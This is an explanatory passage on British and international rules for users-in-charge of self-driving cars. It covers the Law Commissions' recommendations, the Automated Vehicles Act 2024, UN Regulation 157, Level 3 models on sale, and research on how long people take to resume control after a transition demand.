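The rules on phones and screens already applied to drivers. Regulation 109 bars a driver from sitting in view of a screen that shows anything except information about driving or the route, so the exception for screens that cut out relaxed the law. It suits built-in screens because the car can blank them, which removes the distraction and adds to the warning. A phone keeps playing, and its owner has to decide to stop looking at it and then find somewhere to put it. Some respondents also feared that people would balance screens on their laps, where an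 inflating airbag could cause injury. Makers had a commercial interest too, since being able to deal with email helps sell these features.

The distinction is not entirely consistent. A paperback can't shut off automatically when the car issues a transition demand, and its reader also has to put it down, yet Recommendation 4 would not make reading it an offence. The Commissions defended the bans as a cautious initial approach until more was known about how people respond to transition demands, and designed them to be easy to undo. Ministers could introduce the ban on sleeping through regulations, without a new Act, and could later remove any of the bans in the same way.

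Recommendation 3 left the other activities to guidance, which regulators would write and the government would publish in the Highway Code, the official guide to Britain's road rules. The Commissions suggested separate lists of acceptable and unacceptable activities. The lists could differ between types of feature, because an absorbing activity takes longer to leave and needs a longer transition period. Bryan Reimer of MIT had suggested calculating the period from the activities the rules typically allowed. But the lists should not differ between manufacturers, or people would have to relearn the rules when they changed cars.

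Guidance is a weak way to reach people. Courts take the Highway Code into account, but breaching it is not a crime in itself. In a 2019 poll, a third of motorists said they had not read the Code since their driving test. Criminal bans also have limits. The Commissions quoted the RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, which told a government call for evidence in 2020 that drivers still routinely used handheld devices even though the penalties had been raised repeatedly.

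### Licence, alcohol and liability

A user-in-charge may have to drive at a few seconds' notice, so they must be fit to drive for the whole journey. Recommendation 40 would make it an offence to be a user-in-charge without the right licence, while disqualified, after a false declaration about a disability, with uncorrected poor eyesight, under the influence of drink or drugs, or over the limit for alcohol or a controlled drug. A drunk owner therefore couldn't legally travel home alone in a car that needs a user-in-charge. Of the 71 people and organisations who answered the question, 59 agreed with the proposal.

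The Commissions also tried to stop people from avoiding this in obvious ways. A person who helped a drunk friend into the driving seat and switched the system on would commit an offence. So would passengers who all sat in the back to avoid responsibility, if they knew or ought to have known that the car needed someone in charge.

The user-in-charge would keep the duties that have nothing to do with moment-to-moment driving, such as insuring the car, securing its load and making sure that children wear seat belts. They would lose their immunity if they tampered with the system, for example by pointing a hairdryer at a temperature sensor to make the car drive in freezing weather. French law went further and protected only people who had switched the system on in line with its terms of use. The Commissions rejected that condition because it would encourage makers to write ever longer terms.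 If the terms excluded heavy rain, for example, the person would have to judge whether the rain was too heavy to use the system. The Commissions instead wanted cars designed so that the system would not switch on in such conditions.

| Moment | Who answers for the way the car drives |
|---|---|
| The self-driving feature is on | The company that put the car forward for authorisation |
| The car has issued a transition demand and the person has not yet taken over | The company |
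| The person takes over | The person, with a special defence at first |
| The transition period ends and nobody has taken over | The person |

People may take over when something has already gone wrong. The Commissions gave the example of a car that turns the wrong way into a one-way street, so that its user breaks the law as soon as they take control. In 2020 they had proposed a defence for cases in which a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence". The Bar Council, which represents barristers, thought this too strict. Connected Places Catapult, an innovation centre, described a person who looks up from another activity, sees that a crash is imminent and does their best. A driver who had been paying attention to the road might have avoided the crash.

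Under Recommendation 47, the test is therefore whether the person's driving fell below the standard "reasonably expected of a competent and careful driver in the circumstances". This test is fairer to someone who has only just looked up. It applies to the period "immediately following a handover", which the Commissions did not define in seconds either.

Under Recommendation 48, a person who never responded to a transition demand would become the driver in law when the transition period ended. Missing the demand would not automatically be an offence, because liability would depend on what the car did next. If it parked safely and legally at the roadside, the person would not have committed a driving offence. If it stopped in an active motorway lane, they could be guilty of stopping there unnecessarily, and possibly of careless or dangerous driving. Two people who ignored identical signals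 could therefore face quite different penalties if one car was better at stopping safely.

The Uniform Law Commission, which writes model laws for American states, had taken the opposite approach in 2019. Under its model, the company remains responsible until a person deliberately takes over. According to the British Commissions' summary, it reasoned that driving is a serious responsibility that people should accept rather than acquire by doing nothing. It also thought that self-preservation already gives people a motive to respond to the alarm, and that the company is best able to make the alarm more insistent, call the police or stop the person using the feature again.

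These are good reasons to doubt that Recommendation 48 would change anyone's behaviour when the alarm sounds, since someone who has slept through a vibrating seat won't respond to the threat of a fine. The recommendation might deter people from taking risks earlier in the trip, but the bans on sleep, phones and alcohol should already prevent most of those risks. The Commissions wanted both liability and the car's own stopping manoeuvre as safeguards, because a stop in lane may not be completely safe.

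Several respondents asked what would happen to a user-in-charge who had a heart attack. Drivers usually have a defence if they could not foresee the medical emergency, but in England and Wales the type of defence depends, oddly, on whether the courts regard the cause as internal. One diabetic defendant, who had taken insulin and then not eaten, could plead automatism, meaning that his conduct was involuntary. Another, who had not taken his insulin, had to plead insanity. The Commissions thought that this law needed reform for every driving offence, not only for missed transition demands.

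### Blow-outs, road signs and sirens

The sharpest disagreements were over events that occur without a transition demand. The Commissions held that the user-in-charge need not respond to any of these events by driving. SAE and several governments expected more of the user, at least in the rules and proposals that the Commissions examined between 2020 and 2022.

SAE expected that a person at Level 3 who felt a tyre burst would switch on the hazard lights and pull onto the shoulder. The Commissions replied that even attentive drivers tend to panic and brake hard, and that 612 people died in American incidents involving blow-outs in 2019. Someone watching a film would probably do worse, and the car itself would be better placed to respond. The 2020 paper also pointed out that under SAE's scheme, neither the person nor the automated driving system has to monitor the car for such mechanical failures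 at Level 3, although the person is supposed to react to them.

Germany had allowed drivers to divert their attention since 2017, provided that they remained *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. They had to take over when the car alerted them to do so, or when it was clear from "obvious circumstances" that the conditions for using the system no longer applied. Members of the Bundesrat, the upper house, gave important road signs and bad weather as examples. But a person who is reading is unlikely to see a road sign, or to realise that the car has failed to follow it. The Commissions concluded that a car whose user must check for obvious circumstances still needs monitoring, and so is not self-driving.

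Japan's 2019 reforms were similar. The person remained a driver and had to recognise at once when conditions were no longer suitable. Professor T. Imai of Hosei University criticised the reforms for adding a duty of continuous monitoring that is not in SAE's definition of Level 3. He thought the law should treat the person as an occupant until the car signalled them to take over.

France required users to take back control immediately to obey a traffic officer or let an emergency vehicle pass. Australia's National Transport Commission recommended in 2021 that users "remain vigilant" for emergency vehicles and mechanical failures, and regain control "without undue delay". The Law Commissions objected that a person might not hear a siren because of deafness or loud music. They thought the Australian wording was less demanding but hard to apply, since a criminal conviction might depend on what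 counted as undue delay.

The French and Australian duties are the hardest to dismiss, because a siren, like a transition demand, is an alarm that people notice without listening for it. But a transition demand reaches several senses and means only that this person must now drive. A siren may be on another road, so to respond properly the person has to work out where it is coming from and whether their car has already detected it. That requires the awareness they gave up when they stopped watching.

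More generally, the Commissions suspected that these duties to notice certain events may really be a list of things the car can't handle, which makers could use to blame people for the car's failures. They accepted that early systems would struggle with fairly common events, such as floods and emergency vehicles. The car would then have to recognise that it was outside its operational design domain and issue a transition demand. It would not have to cope with a meteor strike or a plane landing on the motorway.

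The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, which represents carmakers, agreed with the principle but asked about a small fire inside the car that had not yet affected the system. The Commissions accepted that anyone in the car should respond to such a fire, since doing so is not part of the driving task.

### Taking over at speed and stopping in lane

Some respondents doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without much more than ten seconds' notice. They argued that inactivity tires people, and that drivers lose skill as they drive less. Others wanted shorter periods in some emergencies, such as when a pedestrian was at risk. The Commissions replied that the time must be sufficient, that the evidence could not yet show how much was needed, and that different driving conditions might call for different periods. This is a reasonable way to make law, but it does not refute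 the doubters, and it leaves open the possibility that no practical period is long enough for some roads and activities.

People may also take over by accident, for instance by knocking the steering wheel while looking elsewhere. Insurers wanted a clear "offer and confirm" step before responsibility changed hands. In Recommendation 5, the Commissions called for safeguards against accidental takeovers in international and British vehicle approval rules. They suggested that a car might check where the person was looking, or ignore slight pressure on the wheel.

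A substantial minority thought a car should count as self-driving only if it could reach a safe place out of traffic when nobody responded. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research warned that a car stopped in a live lane could be hit from behind. They were especially worried about features for traffic jams. When a jam clears, traffic can speed up from 50 km/h to 80 or 100 km/h in much less than 45 seconds, while the person is still returning to the task of driving.

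The Commissions declined to require that the car always be able to stop safely outside the traffic. Some British motorways use every lane for traffic and have no hard shoulder, so the rule would hold the car to a higher standard than a human driver. Official advice to a driver who cannot reach a refuge on such a road is to move into the left-hand lane and switch on the hazard lights. The Commissions also feared that a strict rule would delay the technology and its benefits. Regulators could still require more than a stop in lane, and would have to consider the risk of such a stop when deciding whether the whole system was safe enough.

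### Whether passivity also undermines the user-in-charge

The Commissions rejected human supervision because passive people respond badly. They then gave a role in safety to the user-in-charge, who is even more passive than a supervising driver and may have spent the past 40 minutes watching a film instead of facing the road.

Part of the passivity argument does not apply to users-in-charge, because most of the research on long watches concerns people who fail to notice rare signals, and a loud alarm with a vibrating seat largely removes that difficulty. But the alarm gives no information about what is around the car. Bainbridge's plant operators needed to follow the process for a while before they could control it well, and they became clumsy without practice. Extra seconds of warning can help a user-in-charge understand the traffic but won't restore lost skill.

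The duty to stay awake also fits poorly with the evidence on passive fatigue. The Commissions expected users-in-charge to keep track of their own drowsiness, even in a car that monitored them too, but a person who is nodding off would struggle to do that. Allowing email and films may help, because they occupy the mind more than an empty motorway does. Banning too many activities could therefore leave more people asleep when the alarm sounds.

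Giving up supervision also has a drawback, because nobody is watching for failures that the car does not recognise. In the 2018 test-track experiment, 55 of 76 supervising drivers avoided an object that their car had not dealt with. Few would have seen it in time if they had been reading email. A self-driving feature must therefore detect the hazards that a supervising driver would sometimes catch.

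The main protection against an unresponsive person is the car's ability to stop, and where it stops matters a great deal. In an invented example, 100,000 cars each make one motorway trip a day, one trip in 100 produces a transition demand, and 1% of people fail to respond. Ten cars a day would then have to stop by themselves. If they could only stop in lane, all ten would be stationary in live traffic, but if they could reach a refuge nine times out of ten, only one would be. The passivity argument is therefore much stronger against a car that can only stop in its lane than against one that can usually leave the traffic. The Commissions would have allowed regulators to authorise either.

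## The rules and cars that followed the Law Commissions' report

Parliament enacted much of the Commissions' scheme in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which became law on 20 May 2024. In December 2026, nobody in Britain could yet be a user-in-charge, because no car could have the authorisation the Act requires. Drivers in Germany, Japan and parts of the United States had already been able to take their eyes off the road in a handful of models, mostly at low speed.

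### The self-driving test

A car passes the test in section 1 of the Act if it is designed or adapted to have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and if it can do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". According to the government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), a car that needs such monitoring to be safe or legal does not pass.

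As the Commissions wanted, the line between driver assistance and self-driving depends on the maker's intention as well as the system's ability, so a very capable system remains driver assistance if its maker designed it for supervised use.

A car passes or fails for particular places and circumstances. The explanatory notes give the example of a car that can drive itself only on motorways in daylight. Each authorisation must specify where a feature may drive the car, how it switches on and off, and whether it needs a user-in-charge. A car drives "legally" if its risk of breaking traffic law is acceptably low.

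Parliament was more specific about safety than the Commissions, who had left the standard to ministers. Section 2 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Commissions had consulted on this standard and two others.

### Transition demands in the Act

Section 7 does not fix a number of seconds either. It requires ministers to make rules that achieve five things, as far as is reasonably practicable:

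- anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the transition demand, including disabled people;
- the transition period is long enough for the person to prepare to take control and then take it;
- the car keeps driving itself safely and legally during that period;
- the car gives a further signal when the period ends;
- the car deals safely with a person who has not taken over.

The Commissions wanted a signal that reached several senses and enough time for the person to regain situational awareness. Section 7 has similar requirements but mentions neither several senses nor situational awareness. The second omission could matter, because a person can have their hands on the wheel and feel prepared without knowing what is in the next lane. The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), describes the transition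 period as time to regain situational awareness. The detailed rules will have to establish whether the period must be long enough for that.

Section 57 covers one of the events France expected users to notice themselves. A police officer who could order a driver to stop may give the same order to the car. The car can respond by immediately issuing a transition demand and telling the person what the officer wants. The order binds the person when they take over or when the transition period ends, whichever comes first. The car therefore has to recognise the officer, and the person can keep reading until it does.

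### When the user-in-charge's immunity ends

While the feature is on, the user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. Offences that concern the person's own condition or qualifications, such as drink-driving or driving without a licence, still apply.

The immunity can continue after a person takes over, as in the Commissions' example of a car that has turned the wrong way into a one-way street. Under section 47, the person is not guilty of an offence that results from what the car did, unless their own driving after the takeover fell below the standard expected of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances" and contributed to the offence. The Commissions had recommended a similar test, but only for the period "immediately following a handover". Under the Act, the immunity has no time limit and depends instead on what caused the offence.

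The Department for Transport's summary of this rule is stricter than the Act. It limits the protection to cases where careful and competent driving "could not have avoided the offence", which is close to the wording the Commissions dropped after the Bar Council criticised it. A court would apply the Act, but a driver who read only the summary would think they had less protection than they do.

As the Commissions recommended, a person loses the immunity mainly by letting a transition period run out. Section 48 adds an exception for offences that result from the car breaching its own requirements for dealing safely with an unresponsive person. Oddly, someone who sleeps through the alarm can therefore keep the immunity if the car's stop breaches those requirements, but lose it if the requirements permit a stop in a live lane and the car makes one correctly.

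Losing immunity does not make a person guilty. Section 49 treats them as a driver who behaved as they actually did and does not attribute the car's movements to them. A prosecutor would presumably have to show that sitting still while the alarm sounded was itself an offence.

The person must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. But someone who relies on the exception for a badly behaved car needs only enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In either case, the best evidence is likely to be the car's record of when it sounded the alarm.

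The immunity also does not cover unpaid tolls, or parking offences after the person has chosen to leave the car. It does not protect someone who deliberately interferes with the equipment so that the feature works where it is not authorised.

Parliament also adopted versions of the Commissions' proposed offences covering empty driving seats and unsafe cars. Using a vehicle with nobody in position to control it would carry up to two years in prison, unless a licensed operator oversees the journey and the car is authorised to travel that way. The offence isn't limited to automated vehicles, so it would probably also cover a driver who leaves their seat while driver assistance is on. A user-in-charge would commit a separate offence by switching on the self-driving feature in a car in an obviously dangerous condition. If someone died, the maximum sentence for either offence would be life imprisonment.

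### The position in December 2026

None of these rules had taken effect by 12 June 2026, the date to which the government's online text of the Act is current. Two small changes came into force on 1 January 2026, extending to software the offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027.

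An earlier start is unlikely because ministers cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement of safety principles. The transport minister Simon Lightwood published a draft for consultation in June 2026 and said the final version would go to Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*).

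Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles* lists the draft's ten principles. Cars should, for example, obey traffic law, respond to hazards early, interact safely with emergency services and drive themselves only within the limits of their design. The government chose to hold cars to the standard of careful and competent human drivers instead of a higher one. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard and that a British rule stricter than the international one could delay cars that would save lives.

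The government's consultation on the draft cites Waymo's American robotaxis, which had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Nobody was behind the wheel on those journeys, so the figure is evidence that a car can drive well without a person in reserve, but it doesn't measure whether a person who has been reading can take over.

The draft principles leave out handing control back to a user-in-charge, which the government will deal with elsewhere in the rules. So far it has only asked for evidence. Its call for evidence, open from December 2025 to March 2026, asked:

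- whether there should be a minimum transition period, and how long;
- whether the demand should vary with the situation or the user;
- whether all makes of car should signal it in the same way;
- whether users-in-charge need training, and how often.

In October 2026 techUK, the technology industry's trade association, expected a consultation on the wider rules around the turn of the year (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*). The government had still not set a number of seconds, nearly five years after the Commissions declined to do so.

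The Act treats a user-in-charge as a driver for most purposes, so the ban on handheld phones carries over, and the Department for Transport confirmed that it would remain. The Department also said that people would be able to use a built-in screen, because it will switch off when the car issues a transition demand. But the Department also asked whether the government should lift any of the existing bans, so the phone rule could still change.

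The law on sleeping was less settled. According to the Department, a user-in-charge must be awake, but nothing in the part of the Act that deals with users-in-charge makes sleeping an offence. The Commissions had recommended that ministers create one by regulations. The Act lets ministers change how existing traffic law applies to users-in-charge, but that power was not in force in June 2026. Prosecutors usually charge a driver who falls asleep with careless or dangerous driving, and the immunity covers both. Without a separate offence, someone who slept through an uneventful trip might not have broken the law.

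Other parts of the scheme moved faster. The government laid regulations in April 2026 to license passenger services, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). In September, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in London in self-driving taxis that a licensed safety driver still supervised from behind the wheel (Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026)).

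From 7 January 2027, sellers may not describe a vehicle as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" unless it is officially recognised as such (Lewis Silkin's *Automated Vehicle Marketing Rules* (2026)). The rule should make it harder to sell a car that needs supervision under a name that suggests it doesn't. The government can also prosecute sellers who use other terms to create the same confusion, according to the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026).

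### How UN Regulation 157 works

The most detailed rules for a driver on call are in UN Regulation 157, which has been in force since 22 January 2021. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed for long periods on motorway-type roads. The systems may be used only where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit for the systems was 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in 2023 raised it to 130 km/h and allowed the car to change lanes.

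The system is off whenever the car starts, and the driver has to switch it on deliberately. It will activate only if the equipment is working and the road and weather are within its design limits. The driver must also be in the seat, with the belt fastened, and available to take over.

The car then checks that the driver remains available, which is a much looser requirement than watching the road. It must find at least two signs of availability within the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. A driver watching a film passes this check easily, though one who is asleep should fail it. If the car can't confirm that the driver is available, it warns them, and after no more than 15 seconds it issues a transition demand. It also issues a transition demand if the driver unfastens the belt or leaves the seat.

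Most demands for the driver to take over should result from events on the road. If the car can foresee the event, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop beforehand if nobody responds. If the event is unexpected, such as roadworks missing from its map, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The built-in screen then stops showing anything unrelated to driving. The car continues to drive, and the warning must become more insistent within four seconds.

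The driver takes over by using the controls. A light knock on the steering wheel should not count as a takeover, because the system must ignore any force below a set threshold. This partly addresses the Commissions' concern about accidental takeovers.

If nobody responds, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared, firm but well short of an emergency stop. The driver can still take over while the car slows. After a complete stop, the system stays off until somebody restarts the car.

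The table shows how far a car would travel if it held its speed for the full ten seconds and then braked at that rate.

| Speed when the demand begins | Distance in ten seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 metres | 35 metres | 201 metres |
| 95 km/h | 264 metres | 87 metres | 351 metres |
| 130 km/h | 361 metres | 163 metres | 524 metres |

After a severe failure of the car or the system, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once, without giving the driver the ten seconds. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer to avoid it without waiting for the driver.

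Regulation 157 also addresses Bryan Reimer's objection that a car able to wait safely for its driver should be able to stop by itself, by requiring every approved car to be able to do both. But a car can satisfy the rule by stopping in its lane, where another vehicle could hit it from behind.

### The wider UN rules of 2026

A UN forum approved a broader set of rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The British government expected the rules to come into force in early 2027.

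Regulation 157 sets detailed requirements for one kind of feature. The new rules cover automated driving more generally and rely more on the maker to demonstrate safety. The maker must have a safety management system that includes monitoring cars already on the road, and must present a safety case backed by evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. As a general standard, the car should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

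The Department for Transport called the ten-second minimum "a de facto international benchmark", but the draft of the new rules had no minimum. Each maker would have to justify its transition period in the safety case, much as the Law Commissions had proposed. Approval authorities will therefore have to challenge the maker's data, as the British scheme would also require.

Another UN body, the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, oversees the international conventions on road traffic and shares responsibility for what people may do in the meantime. By 2018 it had worked out two principles: an activity other than driving must not prevent the person from responding when the car signals them to take over, and it must be consistent with the way the system is meant to be used. The first principle clearly rules out sleep for anyone who may have to take over. Neither principle settles whether a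 person may type on a laptop, because that depends on how quickly people can put it aside and understand what is happening on the road.

### Level 3 cars on sale

Honda released the first such car in 2021, leasing 100 of its Legend saloons in Japan. The car drove itself in motorway queues at up to about 50 km/h while the person watched television on the built-in screen. Honda stopped making the Legend by the end of that year, when car production ended at the factory that built it, so the model's discontinuation is weak evidence of how well the feature worked.

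Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, on its S-Class and EQS saloons. The person in the driver's seat could watch a film or browse the internet on the central screen at up to 60 km/h in heavy motorway traffic, but could not sleep or leave the seat. The company later sold a version in California and Nevada, and in 2025 it raised the system's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h. BMW introduced a similar feature on its 7 Series in Germany in 2024, limited to 60 km/h.

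Mercedes then left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class it launched in January 2026. Press reports attributed the decision to weak demand and high costs. Stellantis, whose brands include Peugeot and Jeep, had reportedly shelved its own Level 3 system in 2025 for similar reasons.

In January 2026 Mondaq named Tesla, Mercedes, BMW, Ford and General Motors among the makers still refining or developing "eyes off" systems for private cars. General Motors has announced one for 2028. In December 2025 China approved two Level 3 models for use on specified roads, one at speeds up to 50 km/h and the other up to 80 km/h.

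This record shows that makers can build cars for a driver who takes over on request, and can persuade regulators to approve them, but it is poor evidence about whether people take over safely. A buyer may reject a feature because it costs several thousand euros and works only in traffic queues, even if every takeover goes smoothly. Much better evidence on whether the role is practical would be how often the cars issued transition demands, how many people missed them, and how well those who responded drove in the first half-minute, which sales figures don't include.

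The commercial record counts against the Commissions' hope that the legal line would reward makers whose cars need no watching. So far, a hands-free Level 2 system can offer a buyer more motorway miles at higher speeds than a Level 3 system, because the maker can rely on the driver to catch the system's mistakes. A Level 3 system has to detect those mistakes itself, which requires expensive sensors and backup equipment.

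Carmakers could make the feature more attractive by raising its maximum speed, as Mercedes did. But the early cars worked in slow traffic, where the on-call role is easiest and a late takeover or a stop in lane does the least harm. Their record there can't show that the same person could take over safely at 130 km/h.

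## How long a person needs to regain awareness and take over

In most takeover experiments, people start to steer or brake about three seconds after the alarm, well within the ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157. But they have other things to do in that time, and they often steer before they understand the traffic.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading the news on the car's built-in screen when the alarm sounds. She has to notice it and realise that she must take over. She looks up, puts her hands on the wheel and moves her feet to the pedals. She has to see the vehicles around her, including those behind, understand what they are doing, and decide whether to brake, change lanes or carry on. After acting, she still has to settle into steady driving. The steps overlap, so she may have her hands on the wheel before she has checked a mirror.

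The physical steps of taking over are quick. Christian Gold and Klaus Bengler, ergonomists in Munich, reported in 2014 that drivers first looked at the road after 0.7 to 0.9 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. Drivers who had more warning were slower to do both.

Most researchers report a single figure, the takeover time, which runs from the alarm to the start of manual driving. They disagree about when manual driving starts. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that some researchers count it from the moment the driver puts a hand back on the wheel or presses a button. Others count it from the first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way.

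Even the stricter definition covers only the start of the driver's response. By this measure, a driver who steers towards a lane she has not checked has taken over, so a short takeover time is weak evidence that the takeover was safe.

### Five or seven seconds' warning

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested how much warning a distracted driver needs before an obstacle. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator, in a car that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring, and gave them a search task on a tablet. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved away to reveal a crash in their lane, and an alarm sounded five seconds before impact for half the drivers and seven seconds before for the other half. A separate group drove the same route manually, without an alarm.

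| Average result | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after the alarm | 2.06 seconds | 3.10 seconds |
| First steering after the alarm | 2.27 seconds | 3.65 seconds |
| Peak acceleration, drivers taking over | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, manual drivers | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The acceleration figures, which include both braking and swerving, were two to three times as high for drivers who took over as for those who had been driving all along. Even with seven seconds to react, drivers who took over were rougher than manual drivers with five. Some of the people with five seconds stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

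Drivers given two more seconds of warning took about 0.8 seconds longer on average to take over, which left them 1.2 more seconds for the manoeuvre. Only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder. Gold and colleagues had left the middle lane empty, but they pointed out that a car in the blind spot could have caused a collision.

The groups were small, with 28 usable results from the automated drives and 13 from the manual ones. The difference in force between the two warning times could be due to chance. The difference between the automated and manual drives is more convincing, and it suggests that a person can respond within three seconds and still be poorly prepared to drive.

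### Takeovers without a hurry

Most requests for a driver to take over should be less urgent than a crash appearing ahead, so Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers with no emergency. They observed 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph, according to *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, an article in the engineering magazine *Eureka*. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. When they had another task to do, they responded more slowly and their times varied more.

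The driver who took the longest, 25.7 seconds, may not have needed that much time. People who see no danger may finish reading a paragraph, adjust the seat and check the mirrors before they take the wheel. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report that Eriksson and Stanton's review found that drivers without time pressure typically took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to take over than those under pressure.

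Takeover time depends on how much people choose to hurry as well as how fast they can respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes two experiments with very different results. In one, participants who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In the other, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and participants took over after an average of 19.8 seconds. Differences in ability alone can't explain a gap that large.

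Regulators cannot use slow, unhurried takeovers as proof that ten seconds is too short for an urgent one. Emergency experiments also don't measure how soon people will respond to a routine demand, or how much they would choose to prepare if they had time. Eriksson and Stanton warned against using such experiments to set the notice for ordinary takeovers.

### Rebuilding a picture of the traffic

Lu's doctoral thesis at Delft, *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (2020), tested how long people need to understand a traffic scene, without asking them to steer. Thirty-four people watched clips of traffic that lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the other cars on a plan of the road and indicated how fast each was going compared with their own. They judged the number of cars more accurately after longer clips, but this improvement levelled off somewhere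 between 7 and 12 seconds.

Another 32 people watched similar clips, some of which showed a car ahead slowing to a stop. They had to choose whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or leave the automation in control. After watching a hazardous scene for nine seconds, they chose correctly only 75% of the time. In the one-second clips, the hazard ahead kept people from checking the rear-view mirror.

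These viewers had some advantages over a person in a real car, since they were already looking at the screen and knew what the researcher would ask. Someone reading would need up to another second to look up, so forming a picture of the traffic might take roughly 8 to 13 seconds. Counting cars also tests mostly perception, the lowest of Endsley's three levels of situational awareness. But a driver can often slow down safely without knowing exactly how many cars are nearby, so the test may demand more than a simple takeover does.

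People tend to take control after about three seconds, when Lu's viewers were still working out what was around them. Giving people more notice does not necessarily make them wait until they understand their surroundings. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds before the car reached its limit. Their average takeover times were 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 seconds respectively, so those with 15 seconds typically took over with about 12 left.

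Using the controls ends the transition period, and in Britain it would generally make the person responsible for the driving. A long period therefore helps only people who look around before they take the wheel. After an early takeover, the time left before the car reaches its limit can still give the driver more room to slow down or change lanes.

One way to help drivers prepare to take over is to ask them to watch the road first. Lu tested this with 41 drivers in a simulator. The car asked them to watch the road 12 seconds before it reached a zebra crossing. It asked them to take over only if pedestrians crossed, and did so five seconds before it would have hit the pedestrians. Drivers performed better with both requests than with the takeover request alone, and they reported less workload and more trust in the car.

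This method is hard to reconcile with the British distinction between a supervising driver and a user-in-charge. A car that would be unsafe if the person ignored the request to watch would fail the self-driving test, because it would need monitoring. If the car would remain safe, the request could help the person prepare to drive.

### The average driver and the slow one

At 70 mph, a car travels about 31 metres a second, or about 310 metres in ten seconds. Liang and colleagues' review includes an experiment with a ten-second warning, in which the median driver took over after 3.5 seconds and the slowest after 6.7. At 70 mph, they would have travelled about 110 and 210 metres. The slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have travelled about 800 metres, nearly 500 of them after the first ten seconds.

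An average can conceal large differences in how many people respond too late. Takeover times have a long slow tail, since nobody can respond in less than no time but some people take far longer than usual. A simple way to represent this is to assume that the logarithm of takeover time follows a bell curve. The share of people who take longer than a time t is then

P(T > t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/m) / s)

where m is the median, s measures how much people vary, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The table compares two invented groups with the same median. For the more uniform group s is 0.35, and for the more varied one it is 0.5.

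| | More uniform drivers | More varied drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Median takeover time | 3.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Mean takeover time | 3.7 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| One person in 20 takes longer than | 6.2 seconds | 8.0 seconds |
| Share who take longer than ten seconds | 0.14% | 1.8% |
| Late responses per million demands | About 1,350 | About 17,900 |

The means differ by only a quarter of a second, but the varied group has 13 times as many late responses. When a driver responds too late, the car has to stop by itself, perhaps in a live lane, so a safety rule must account for the slowest responses. In The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, Stanton urged designers to accommodate the full range of response times rather than the mean or median.

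A rule cannot set a transition period long enough for every driver, because some may never respond. Very early warnings also have a drawback, because drivers may treat them as false alarms. The right length depends partly on how safely the car can stop itself if the driver doesn't take over in time.

### Phones and built-in screens

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on what lengthens takeover. They combined 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants and found an overall average of 2.72 seconds. They also compared conditions within the same experiments, which helps isolate the effect of each change.

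| Change | Difference in average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer | Statistically significant |
| Doing a visual task with the hands free, instead of no task | 0.29 seconds longer | Statistically significant |
| Having more time available | 1.35 seconds longer | Statistically significant |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter | Statistically significant |
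| Having the eyes closed, instead of being alert with no task | 1.19 seconds longer | Five or fewer experiments |
| Having other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds longer | Five or fewer experiments |
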